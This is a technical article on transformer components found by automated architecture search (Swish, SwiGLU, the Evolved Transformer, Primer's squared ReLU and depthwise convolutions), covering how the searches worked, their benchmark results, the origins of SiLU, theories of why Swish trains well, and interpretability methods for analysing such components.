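# Search-discovered components in transformers and how interpretability research handled them

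## Transformer parts, automated search and the methods used to read a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training by repeated small corrections. People usually rely on intuition and experiment to choose a network's architecture, which is the set of operations it performs, their order and their inputs. In the late 2010s researchers at Google automated part of this choice with programs that generated designs, trained them and kept those that scored best. This procedure, called architecture search, produced the activation function Swish, two revised versions of the transformer (the Evolved Transformer and Primer) and the base network of EfficientNet, a family of image-recognition models.

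Most open language models now use Swish as part of a layer design called SwiGLU. A search produces a design and a score but no explanation, so any account of why these parts work had to come later. Some of it came from people who study training, and some from interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network does internally.

### One token through a transformer block

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from those before it. The model turns every token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. NVIDIA's reports *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) give lengths of 4,096 and 8,192 for two recent models. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. Every layer reads the vector and adds something to it, which all later layers can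 read. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

Attention moves information between positions. Take the token "it" in "The cat sat down because it was tired". Three learned matrices multiply the vector at each position to give a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at "it" with the key at each position up to and including "it" gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

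output at position t = Σⱼ aₜⱼ vⱼ, where aₜⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qₜ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of a key. If "cat" scores far above the rest, the output is mostly the value from "cat", so information about the cat moves to the position of "it". Several such attention heads run in parallel, each with its own matrices, and another matrix maps their outputs back into the residual stream.

The MLP layer processes each position separately. It consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream vector x (after a rescaling step) with its own input weights wᵢ, passes the result through an activation function φ, and multiplies a fixed output vector uᵢ by what comes out:

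MLP(x) = Σᵢ φ(wᵢ · x) uᵢ

The sum goes into the residual stream. Without the nonlinear function φ, the layer would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication, however many neurons it had. After the last block, a matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Many models from 2026 replace the single MLP layer with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller MLPs from which a router picks a few for each token. In Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a large open model from China, the router picks 16 of 896. Some models also alter the residual stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that carries several parallel streams and mixes them at every layer. The mixing matrix has non-negative entries, and each of its rows and columns adds up to one, so the mixing cannot amplify the signal. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*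 that Kimi K3 instead links the stream across layers, using attention scores to weight each contribution. The single stream is still the right place to start, but tools that assume it need adapting for such models.

### Activation functions and depthwise convolutions

The simplest common activation function is ReLU, which passes positive inputs and blocks negative ones:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

GELU smooths the corner at zero:

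GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below x. Swish has the same form but replaces Φ with the sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which gives x · σ(x). For an input of 2, ReLU gives 2, GELU about 1.95 and Swish about 1.76. For an input of −1, they give 0, −0.16 and −0.27. For large positive inputs, all three are close to a straight line, a property that *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) calls the open positive tail of Swish. The difference for negative inputs matters to anyone reading a network, because a ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero on many inputs where a GELU or Swish neuron nearly always contributes a little.

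In all of these cases, the neuron reads the stream once. Each neuron in a gated MLP instead multiplies two separate readings of the stream. SwiGLU is the gated MLP that applies Swish to one of the readings before multiplying them.

Depthwise convolution is a much smaller operation, which mixes neighbouring positions. Raschka suggests looking at a single channel, meaning one entry of the vector, followed along the text. The convolution multiplies the channel's value at the current token and at the few tokens before it by learned weights, and adds up the results:

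yₜ = w₀xₜ + w₁xₜ₋₁ + w₂xₜ₋₂ + w₃xₜ₋₃

Here t is the position, x the channel's value before the filter and y its value after it. This filter has a width of 4, a common choice, and every channel has its own four weights. "Depthwise" means that each channel is filtered separately, so the operation takes little compute. With 4,096 channels it has 16,384 weights, whereas a full matrix from 4,096 channels to 4,096 channels has nearly 17 million.

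### How an architecture search works

An architecture search needs a search space, a search method and a score. People define the search space, which is the set of designs the program may propose. For an activation function, it might contain every formula built from a few elementary operations. For a whole transformer, it might be a list of slots, each with a set of possible layer types, widths and connections.

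The search method determines which designs to try next. An exhaustive search tries every design. In a reinforcement-learning search, a second network proposes designs and is trained to propose ones that score well. An evolutionary search keeps a population of designs, copies a good one with a random change, trains the copy and discards a weak member. The score is usually accuracy or prediction error on data held back from training.

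Limited computing power shapes all of these choices. Five slots with ten options each give 100,000 designs, and at one hour of training per design, a single processor would need more than eleven years to test them all. Researchers therefore tend to train small models briefly and hope that the ranking of designs carries over to large ones. Sometimes it doesn't, so later replications at other sizes are very important.

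Calling a component "found by search" can also overstate how much the program contributed to its design. The program selects only from what people put into the search space, and people sometimes simplify the winning design afterwards, keeping only the changes that seem to matter.

### Tools for reading a trained network

A network's layout does not show what its weights have learned. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: splitting it into parts, proposing a role for each part, and testing the proposal. Neurons are the obvious parts to start with because the architecture already defines them.

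Researchers commonly guess at a neuron's role by running a large body of text through the model and collecting the passages that activate the neuron most strongly. If those passages all concern chess, a reasonable first guess is that the neuron responds to chess. But the passages show only the neuron's strongest activations, and its weaker ones may have nothing to do with chess.

Ablation tests such a guess by setting the neuron's activation to zero, or to its average, and measuring how the model's predictions change. Attribution estimates how much each part of the model contributed to one output, often using gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each internal value changes. One gradient calculation covers every neuron, while ablation needs a separate run for each. But a gradient describes only small changes, so it can mislead where the function bends sharply.

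The larger difficulty is that many neurons have no single role. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a polysemantic neuron in a small language model, one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern across many neurons. A layer with 512 neurons could track thousands of features of text this way. The patterns overlap, but this does limited harm if only a few of the features occur in any one passage.

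Neurons can respond to more than one feature even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and found that neurons still responded to multiple features. They explain this with a toy case in which four features are equally likely, each predicts a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. They concluded that changes of architecture would not produce fully readable language models. The one-neuron example does not show how strongly large models favor such mixed neurons, but it gives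 a reason to doubt that changing the activation function would be enough to make each neuron respond to a single feature.

Their alternative was to give up neurons as the unit of analysis. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a vector of activations x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each feature has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ(x), and b is a constant offset. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the total strength of the features, and the second penalty pushes most strengths to zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. They used 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and found features that were easier to interpret than the neurons. A transcoder has a similar form, but it takes the input of an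 MLP layer and learns to reproduce the layer's output, so that it can stand in for the layer.

Neither tool reproduces its target exactly. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, which raised its error to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. They also point out that these dictionaries describe activations but don't explain the weights and nonlinear functions that produce them. This is a serious gap for the study of components, because a list of the features in a gated layer may not show what the gate contributed.

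Some researchers have instead designed activation functions to make networks easier to interpret, such as SoLU, which encourages few neurons to be active at once. According to Sharkey and colleagues, many such attempts have fallen short on performance, and superposition has returned anyway.

### Three separate questions about a component

Someone who asks why Swish works may be asking any of several things, and the evidence for each is different.

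A component's formula specifies what it computes, whether a program found the component or a person designed it. The formula for Swish, for example, is fully known.

Explaining why a component improves training requires comparisons between networks trained with and without it, or a theory of how it changes the course of training. Many components enter common use based only on such comparisons, with the theory missing or disputed.

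To find out what a trained model uses the component for, a researcher has to trace what particular neurons do with it, using the tools above. The answer can differ between two models with identical layouts.

*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* replaced Swish inside SwiGLU with a function that peaks at a small positive input and then closes off. Language models trained with this function from the start followed nearly the same training curves as SwiGLU models. Yet suppressing the large positive responses in finished SwiGLU models reduced performance at both model sizes tested, so those models did depend on the open tail. The researchers suggest that a model adapts to whatever gate it has during training. If so, an ablation can show what a trained model relies on without showing why the component was a good choice.

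### Origins and present use

| Component | Origin | Year | In mainstream language models of 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU (for comparison) | Hand | 2016 | Yes, in a minority, such as Gemma |
| Swish (SiLU) | Search; people had also proposed the plain form by hand | 2017 | Yes, mostly inside SwiGLU |
| Evolved Transformer block | Search, starting from the hand-designed transformer | 2019 | No, not as a block |
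| EfficientNet | Both: a searched base network and a hand-written scaling rule | 2019 | Not applicable: an image network |
| SwiGLU | Both: a hand-designed gate and the search-found Swish | 2020 | Yes, the usual choice |
| Squared ReLU, from Primer | Search | 2021 | Yes, in a minority, such as Nemotron 3 Nano |
| Depthwise convolution on queries, keys and values, from Primer | Search | 2021 | Yes, in a minority, often with changed placement |

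SwiGLU came only partly from search, because people designed the gate and the search supplied only the function inside it. EfficientNet's rules for increasing depth, width and image resolution together were made for image networks, not language models.

The last column is based on open models because the makers of the leading closed models mostly don't publish their designs. SwiGLU is the norm among open models. *Dead Directions* (2026), a mathematical study of network layers, lists LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen as models that use it, and Raschka adds DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of model fact sheets, also records SwiGLU in newer releases, including IBM's Granite 4.1 from April 2026, the small Domyn Edge from October and the 535-billion-parameter Marin from November.

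There are exceptions at both ends of the size range. The two smallest Gemma 4 models, which Google built for phones and similar devices, use GELU. Moonshot AI lists a function called SiTU-GLU for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* describes it as almost identical to SwiGLU near zero but with a ceiling for large inputs, which keeps activations from growing too large in such a large model. SiTU-GLU no longer contains Swish in its exact form.

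Squared ReLU, which squares the output of ReLU, is less widely used. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) specifies it for the model's mixture-of-experts layers, and Raschka records it in the feed-forward layers of a 4-billion-parameter model in the same family from March 2026. His catalogue also includes a German-English model that reuses the Nemotron 3 Nano architecture unchanged. None of the catalogue's 2026 fact sheets describes an Evolved Transformer block.

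Short depthwise convolutions have become fairly common, but models seldom put them exactly where Primer does. Kimi Linear, an earlier Moonshot model, comes closest. Raschka reports that it applies filters of width 4 to the queries, keys and values in 20 of its 27 layers, but those layers replace ordinary attention with a recurrent method that takes less compute. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, filters keys and values but not queries, and adds further filters after the attention and MLP layers. Marin filters the keys, the attention output and the output of the experts. The fact that these models use the same operation is weak evidence that they got it from Primer, and their convolutions may owe more to work on recurrent layers than to Primer's search.

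## Swish: how a search found an activation function and how it was later explained

By 2017 ReLU was the default activation function in deep learning. People had proposed many replacements, but the gains varied between models and datasets, and most practitioners kept ReLU. In *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017), Ramachandran, Zoph and Le of Google used automated search to look for a better function. They considered only functions that take one number and return one number, because these can replace ReLU without any other change to the network.

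### The search

They built every candidate from a "core unit", which applies a function of one variable to each of two inputs and combines the results with a function of two variables:

b(u₁(x₁), u₂(x₂))

Each input is either the number x that a neuron feeds into its activation function or the output of another core unit, so chaining units gives longer formulas. For u the researchers listed about two dozen functions, including x, −x, x², sin(x), tanh(x), max(x, 0), the sigmoid σ(x) and a trainable constant β. For b they listed ten, including addition, multiplication, the maximum and σ(x₁) · x₂.

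ReLU takes one core unit, which computes the maximum of x and 0. Swish also takes one, which puts βx and x into σ(x₁) · x₂ to give σ(βx) · x. People had written this sigmoid gate, which is most of Swish, into the list themselves, and the search had to find that x should go into both sides of it. GELU was harder to reach because even a rescaled version takes two core units, one to add a constant to the error function erf(x) and another to multiply the sum by x.

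A single core unit allows about 6,000 formulas, counting duplicates, and the researchers searched spaces of that size exhaustively. Several units together allow around 10¹² formulas, so for those larger spaces they used a controller, a recurrent network that generates a formula one component at a time, with each choice influencing the next.

Both methods scored each formula by using it as the activation function in ResNet-20, a small image classifier, training the classifier for 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes), and measuring its accuracy on held-out pictures. The exhaustive search kept a list of formulas ranked by accuracy, and the other search used accuracy as the controller's reward.

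### The best functions

Complicated formulas consistently did worse than simple ones, possibly because they are harder to optimise, and the best ones used only one or two core units. The top functions usually fed the raw input x into the last combining step, as ReLU does. Several contained a sine or cosine, mostly added to x or subtracted from it. Functions that used division tended to fail because their output explodes when the denominator nears zero.

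A function that works well in ResNet-20 may not work well in a larger network, so Ramachandran and colleagues retested eight of the search's best functions in three larger image classifiers. The table gives the median accuracy of five runs, in percent, for ResNet-164, Wide ResNet 28-10 and DenseNet 100-12, in that order. CIFAR-100 is a harder version of the picture set, with 100 classes.

| Function | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
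|---|---|---|
| ReLU, for comparison | 93.8 / 95.3 / 94.8 | 74.2 / 77.8 / 83.7 |
| x · σ(βx) | 94.5 / 95.5 / 94.9 | 75.1 / 78.0 / 83.9 |
| max(x, σ(x)) | 94.3 / 95.3 / 94.8 | 74.8 / 78.6 / 84.2 |
| cos(x) − x | 94.1 / 94.8 / 94.6 | 75.2 / 76.6 / 81.8 |
| min(x, sin(x)) | 94.0 / 95.1 / 94.4 | 73.4 / 77.1 / 74.3 |
| (tan⁻¹(x))² − x | 93.9 / 94.7 / 94.9 | 75.2 / 76.7 / 83.1 |
| max(x, tanh(x)) | 93.9 / 94.2 / 94.5 | 74.8 / 76.0 / 78.6 |
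| sinc(x) + x | 91.5 / 92.1 / 92.0 | 66.1 / 68.3 / 67.9 |
| x · (sinh⁻¹(x))² | 85.1 / 92.1 / 91.1 | 52.8 / 70.6 / 68.1 |

Only x · σ(βx) and max(x, σ(x)) matched or beat ReLU everywhere. The second was ahead on CIFAR-100 in two of the three networks, but the researchers chose the first because it had generalised better in early experiments. They named it Swish.

### Formula, slope and dip

Swish and its derivative are:

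f(x) = x · σ(βx) = x / (1 + e^(−βx))

f′(x) = σ(βx) + βx · σ(βx) · (1 − σ(βx))

Swish is the straight line x/2 when β = 0 and approaches ReLU as β grows. With β = 1, the version most models use, the slope is ½ at zero and approaches 1 for large positive inputs and 0 for large negative ones.

The most visible difference between Swish and ReLU is Swish's shallow dip below zero. The slope is zero at the bottom of the dip, which for β = 1 gives x · σ(x) = x + 1. The solution is x ≈ −1.278, so the minimum value is about −0.278. For other positive values of β, the minimum is at x ≈ −1.278/β and its value is about −0.278/β.

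Ramachandran and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 with β = 1 and found that a large share of the inputs to Swish lay between −5 and 0, which they took as a sign that the dip matters. This is weak evidence, because it shows that the network often uses that region but not that a different shape there would have lowered its accuracy. Testing that would require flattening the dip and training again. They also tested Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), which is smooth and has no dip. It did about as well as Swish on large image networks but much worse on translation. However, Softplus also never outputs zero or a negative number, so the comparison doesn't isolate the dip. None of these tests would show what a trained language model does with the dip.

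The researchers also let training choose β separately for each channel of Mobile NASNet-A, an image classifier small enough for phones. The learned values spread between 0 and 1.5, with a peak near 1, and they concluded that the model was using the extra freedom. But this freedom is narrower than it looks, because for any positive β:

x · σ(βx) = (1/β) · (βx) · σ(βx)

A neuron with an adjustable β therefore computes the same thing as a neuron with β = 1 whose input weights are β times larger and output weights β times smaller. An adjustable β can change the course of training, but it adds almost nothing to what an ordinary MLP layer can compute.

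### Results on ImageNet and translation

The main test was ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The researchers took five existing networks, swapped the activation function and left the rest of each network unchanged. They tried three learning rates for each function, or six in some cases where the first three failed, and kept the best. All five networks had been designed with ReLU, and training stopped at a point chosen for ReLU, so the set-up, if anything, favoured ReLU.

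The Swish paper's abstract gives gains over ReLU of 0.9 percentage points on Mobile NASNet-A and 0.6 on Inception-ResNet-v2, a much larger network. Both figures match the results for Swish with β fixed at 1, when its best of three runs is compared with ReLU's best (74.7% against 73.8%, and 80.4% against 79.8%). With a trainable β, the gains are 1.4 and 0.5 points. The largest gain was 2.2 points, on MobileNet. On Inception-v4 the gain was only 0.1, and Softplus and another smooth function, ELU, did better than Swish. For comparison, a year of architectural work from Inception-v3 to Inception-ResNet-v2 had brought 1.3 points.

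"Searching for Activation Functions" also reports results for a 12-layer transformer trained to translate English into German. On four test sets, Swish with β = 1 scored 0.1 to 0.7 points higher than ReLU in BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. With a trainable β, it scored lower than ReLU on two of the four.

Swish beat ReLU on all nine models. It beat GELU on eight and tied on the other. Ramachandran and colleagues call the improvement over the other functions statistically significant under a sign test, which considers only how often each side wins. Nine wins out of nine would happen by chance about once in 500 tries. Against Softplus, Swish had six wins, two ties and one loss. Leaving out the ties, a result at least that good would happen by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. The GELU result on Mobile NASNet-A comes from a single run, because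 the other two were still training when the researchers submitted the paper. That run reached 74.6%, the same as one of the three Swish runs with β = 1.

### Who had the function first

The function with β = 1 predates this search. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, who proposed GELU, name x · σ(x) the Sigmoid Linear Unit, or SiLU, in *Bridging Nonlinearities and Stochastic Regularizers with Gaussian Error Linear Units*, which they submitted to ICLR 2017. They plot it beside GELU, but mention it mainly to warn that the sigmoid approximates the normal distribution too roughly. In their experience, SiLU did worse than GELU but usually better than ReLU and ELU.

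Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya proposed the same function, which they called SiLU, in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* in February 2017, eight months before Swish. They took it from an energy-based model they had published in 2015 and 2016, and used it in networks that learn to play games. In a simplified Tetris, agents with 50 hidden units averaged 191 points with ReLU, 214 with SiLU, 232 with the plain sigmoid, and 263 with the derivative of SiLU as the activation function.

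In the documentation for *torch.nn.SiLU*, PyTorch's developers credit the GELU paper with coining the name "SiLU" and list the other two papers as later experiments. But the name does not appear in the July 2016 text of *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, so the credit belongs to the conference submission.

The Swish paper changed between versions. The first, from October 2017, was titled *Swish: a Self-Gated Activation Function*, and its abstract proposes x · σ(x) without mentioning a search. It cites neither of the two earlier proposals, and its translation tests don't include GELU. In that version, Ramachandran and colleagues suggested that smoothness, the dip and the lower bound might explain the results, and pointed out a resemblance to nerve cells in the retina.

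The second version, dated 27 October 2017, has the new title and the full account of the search. It adds the trainable β and the comparison with GELU, and acknowledges that Swish with β = 1 is the function of Elfwing and colleagues. The abstract kept the 0.9 and 0.6 from the first version when the definition of Swish changed, so these figures match the fixed-β form. The search appears in the abstract only in the second version, but the first already cites three earlier papers on automated search. This fits better with the researchers having run the search and chosen not to emphasise it than with their having added it afterwards as a story.

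So the program rediscovered a function that people had already derived and tested. The 2017 paper added the adjustable β and evidence that the function did well in large networks.

### Smoothness and gradient flow

An early explanation of ReLU's success was that its slope is 1 for positive inputs, so the training signal passes backwards through many layers without shrinking. Swish with β = 1 has a slope below 1 for inputs under about 1.28, yet it trained better than ReLU. Ramachandran and colleagues concluded that preserving gradients may no longer be a distinct advantage, because residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, carry the signal through deep networks.

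A ReLU neuron stops learning if its input is always negative, because its slope there is zero. Swish has a nonzero slope for negative inputs, except at the bottom of its dip, and unlike ReLU it has no corner at zero. Both properties could plausibly make training easier, but GELU, ELU and Softplus share them. In the translation experiment, all three scored below ReLU on every test set, while Swish with β = 1 scored above it on all four. Smoothness alone therefore can't explain that result. However, the researchers tried only two or three learning rates in that experiment, so some of the gaps may come from tuning.

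### Signal propagation

A more exact theory studies a network before training, when its weights are still random. Suppose that two different pictures pass through the layers. If their internal vectors become more and more alike, the last layers can no longer tell the pictures apart and have little to learn from. If instead tiny differences keep growing, nearly identical pictures end up with unrelated outputs. Between the two cases lies a boundary called the edge of chaos, where:

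σ_w² · E[φ′(√q · Z)²] = 1

Here σ_w² sets the spread of the random weights, φ′ is the slope of the activation function, q is the variance the neurons' inputs settle at, and Z is a standard normal random variable. The left side measures how much a small difference between two inputs grows or shrinks in one layer.

*On the Selection of Initialization and Activation Function for Deep Neural Networks* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2018) applies this analysis to Swish. ReLU reaches the edge at a single setting, and even there the two vectors slowly become alike. Swish reaches it along a curve of settings. In theory, moving along this curve towards small random biases (the offsets added to each neuron's input) can slow the loss of information as much as desired. Tanh, an older S-shaped function, has this property too, but its slope, unlike Swish's, vanishes for large inputs.

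*On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) showed that, on the edge of chaos, the difference between two inputs after l layers shrinks like 1/l² for ReLU and like 1/l for smooth functions such as Swish. Doubling the depth therefore leaves a quarter of the difference with ReLU and half with Swish.

The theorem gives a reason to expect Swish to beat ReLU in very deep plain networks, but it came after the experiments, and the 2018 paper presents it as a theoretical grounding for them. The theorem also covers a class of functions beyond Swish. The paper lists ELU, SELU and Softplus as meeting the same conditions (Softplus would first have to be shifted down so that its value at zero is zero) but does not rank them. GELU is also smooth enough for the 1/l rate.

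The effect's practical importance is less clear. An appendix to *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) describes a 40-layer Swish network trained on handwritten digits from 21 starting points along the edge of chaos. Accuracy was equally good at all of them, even though the theory of Hayou and colleagues predicts the best propagation at those with small offsets. Recognising handwritten digits is easy, so a harder task might still show a difference. Transformers are also further from the theory than these plain networks, since they have residual connections, attention and normalisation. The 2019 paper proves that simple residual connections give a ReLU network the slower 1/l² loss for any spread of weights.

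### Swish as an average over noise

The formula also follows from a simple model of a noisy neuron. Suppose that a neuron with input z is either on, in which case it passes on z, or off, in which case it passes on nothing. If it is on with probability σ(z), its average output is:

z · σ(z) + 0 · (1 − σ(z)) = z · σ(z)

Elfwing and colleagues arrived at their function this way, with z · σ(z) as the average contribution of one hidden unit in their energy-based model. Milletarí and colleagues derived it again in *Mean Field Theory of Activation Functions in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), using statistical mechanics and treating each neuron as a communication channel. In their model, ReLU is the noiseless limit, which matches how Swish approaches ReLU as β grows.

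This is the only explanation that produces the exact formula of Swish, and the version from Elfwing and colleagues is older than the search. But the sigmoid comes from an assumption about the noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel had derived GELU by the same reasoning, using a neuron that is on with probability Φ(x), and they suggest that a third kind of noise might suit sparse inputs. The argument shows where such functions can come from but gives no reason to expect the sigmoid version to train better than the Gaussian one.

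### Swish against GELU

None of these explanations predicts that Swish trains better than GELU, and early experiments gave conflicting results. Hendrycks and Gimpel, who proposed GELU, found that it performed better in experiments mostly on small networks, while Ramachandran and colleagues, who proposed Swish, found that Swish performed better in larger ones.

The two are also nearly the same function if their scale can change. With β = 1.702, Swish stays within about 0.02 of GELU for every input, and a network can absorb that β into its weights. If one of them does train better, the more likely causes are the scale at the start of training and the choice of learning rate. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) proves that SiLU and GELU belong to separate mathematical classes, partly because SiLU's formula becomes infinite at certain complex numbers and GELU's doesn't. But real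 networks don't receive complex inputs, and the proof doesn't show which function trains better.

Raschka calls the choice of SiLU over GELU in language models mostly an engineering preference, since SiLU takes slightly less compute, and considers the move to gated layers such as SwiGLU more important. A later search, which produced Primer in 2021, found a function outside this family, squared ReLU, which has neither a sigmoid nor a dip.

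## The Evolved Transformer: what evolution changed and what survived replication

The search behind Swish changed only one function in the network. Two years later, in *The Evolved Transformer*, So, Liang and Le (2019) let an evolutionary search change nearly everything inside a transformer block, including its layers, their widths and the connections between them. All three worked at Google, and Le had also worked on Swish.

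"The Evolved Transformer" started from the original 2017 transformer, which has two stacks of blocks, an encoder and a decoder. In translation, the encoder processes the source sentence, and each position can attend to words on both sides. The decoder generates the translation one token at a time, and each of its blocks has a second attention layer that attends to the encoder's output.

### What one candidate encodes

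Each candidate is a list of 156 settings. Most of them describe 14 small units, six for the encoder and eight for the decoder. Each unit has two branches, with five settings per branch that specify its input, whether to normalise it, the layer to apply, the output width and the activation function. An eleventh setting determines whether the unit adds, multiplies or concatenates the two results. The last two settings specify how many times the encoder and decoder groups repeat. The units are just enough to represent two ordinary encoder blocks and two decoder blocks, so the original transformer is a possible candidate.

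People chose all the components available to the search. The layer options included attention with 4, 8 or 16 heads, several kinds of convolution and a gated layer, and the three activation functions included Swish. These options still allow about 7 × 10¹¹⁵ combinations. David So and colleagues ruled out some designs that had done badly in early trials, such as those without an unbroken residual path from input to output. They also kept every candidate between 59.1 and 64.1 million parameters, close to the original's 61.1 million, so that a candidate could not score better simply by being much larger.

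### Tournament selection and progressive dynamic hurdles

The program kept a population of 100 candidates, seeded with the original transformer. At each step it drew 30 at random, copied the one with the lowest perplexity on held-out sentences, and changed each setting of the copy with a probability of 2.5%, which comes to about four changes per copy. It trained the new candidate on English–German translation, then drew another 30 and deleted the one with the highest perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

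Full training took 300,000 steps, or 10 hours on one of Google's TPU v2 chips, which was too long to repeat for thousands of candidates. The researchers tried using less data and stopping early, but neither predicted well enough how a candidate would do on the full task. They therefore developed progressive dynamic hurdles, which worked as follows in the main search:

1. The first 5,000 candidates train for 60,000 steps each. The average score of the population then becomes the first hurdle.
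2. The next 5,000 also get 60,000 steps, but any that beat the hurdle get 60,000 more. The average score of the longest-trained members of the population becomes the second hurdle.
3. Among the last 5,000, those that clear both hurdles get another 120,000 steps, for a total of 240,000.

More than 13,000 candidates trained for no more than 60,000 steps. The search used 979 million training steps in total, compared with 3.6 billion if every candidate had trained for 240,000 steps. The drawback is that the search discards designs that learn slowly in the first 60,000 steps but would catch up later. Finally, the researchers trained the top 20 designs in full and kept the one with the lowest perplexity.

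"The Evolved Transformer" first compared several search methods with equal computing budgets, running each three times. The table shows the average perplexity of the best designs after full training. The original transformer had a perplexity of 4.75.

| Starting population | Training per candidate | Candidates | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Hurdles | 6,000 | 4.50 ± 0.01 |
| Random designs | Hurdles | 6,000 | 5.23 ± 0.19 |
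| Transformer | 15,000 steps | 29,714 | 4.57 ± 0.01 |
| Transformer | 30,000 steps | 14,857 | 4.53 ± 0.07 |
| Transformer | 180,000 steps | 2,477 | 4.58 ± 0.05 |
| Transformer | 300,000 steps | 1,486 | 4.61 ± 0.02 |

The search's starting point affected the results far more than the hurdles did. On average, searches that started from random designs found models that performed much worse than the existing human-designed transformer. Stopping every candidate at 30,000 training steps worked nearly as well on average as using the hurdles, and one such search beat every search with hurdles, but results with the fixed cutoff varied much more from run to run.

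The main search took about 1,360 chip-days. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) estimated that it used 7.5 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted 3.2 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, a little less than three passengers' return flights between San Francisco and New York. Their co-authors included So, Liang and Le. An earlier outside estimate of 284 tonnes was 88 times too high, mainly because it assumed the search had trained full-size models.

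### The evolved blocks

One evolved block replaces two ordinary ones. The numbers after the arrows are output widths in a model with a 512-channel residual stream.

| Part | Two original blocks | One evolved block |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, first layer | Self-attention, 8 heads | Gated linear unit |
| Encoder, next layers | MLP with ReLU | Two parallel branches (a per-position layer → 2,048 and a width-3 convolution → 256), then a width-9 separable convolution → 256 |
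| Encoder, the rest | Self-attention, MLP | Unchanged |
| Decoder, first layers | Self-attention (8 heads), then attention to the encoder | The same two in parallel, with 16 heads for self-attention |
| Decoder, next layers | MLP with ReLU | Two parallel separable convolutions (width 11 → 1,024 and width 7 → 256), then another of width 7 → 512 |
| Decoder, the rest | Self-attention, attention to the encoder, MLP with ReLU | The same, with Swish in place of ReLU |
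| Repeats | 3 encoder, 3 decoder | 3 encoder, 4 decoder |

A separable convolution is a depthwise convolution followed by a matrix that mixes the channels at each position. The encoder's width-9 separable convolution goes from 2,048 channels to 256 and needs 9 × 2,048 + 2,048 × 256, or about 543,000 weights. An ordinary convolution of the same size would need 9 × 2,048 × 256, or about 4.7 million.

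The gated linear unit, which Dauphin and colleagues designed by hand in 2017, multiplies two readings of its input entry by entry, after passing one of them through a sigmoid:

GLU(x) = (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx)

The first layer of the evolved encoder block treats each position separately, so it moves no information between words. Where parallel branches have different numbers of channels, the network pads the smaller output with zeros before adding the outputs together. The encoder's width-3 convolution therefore affects only 256 of the 2,048 channels.

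Swish appears only once in the winning design, in the decoder's MLP. The design also contains a gate but does not combine it with Swish. The search space could express that combination, SwiGLU, as a unit that multiplies a Swish branch by a branch with no activation function. Reaching SwiGLU from an ordinary MLP takes several changes to the same unit, and the intermediate steps may not have improved performance.

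### Translation results

So and colleagues trained both architectures 10 to 15 times at each of five sizes. These are the average English–German scores:

| Transformer parameters | BLEU | Evolved Transformer parameters | BLEU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0M | 21.3 | 7.2M | 22.0 | 0.7 |
| 45.8M | 27.3 | 47.9M | 27.7 | 0.4 |
| 61.1M | 27.7 | 64.1M | 28.2 | 0.5 |
| 124.8M | 28.5 | 131.2M | 28.9 | 0.4 |
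| 210.4M | 28.8 | 221.7M | 29.0 | 0.2 |

The Evolved Transformer outscored the original transformer at every size, with 3% to 5% more parameters, but its gain at the largest size was less than a third of its gain at the smallest. The paper's headline claim of 37.6% fewer parameters is based on the 131-million-parameter version, which slightly outscored the 210-million-parameter transformer. The gain also shrank with size in translation into French and Czech, from 0.6 BLEU at the base size to 0.1 at the large one.

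So et al. suspected overfitting or poor tuning at large sizes. When they retuned the depth of both architectures at around 220 million parameters, the gain was 0.3. The best of three runs, with the usual averaging of late checkpoints, set a record of 29.8, above the 29.7 of a hand-designed convolutional model.

### Which changes mattered

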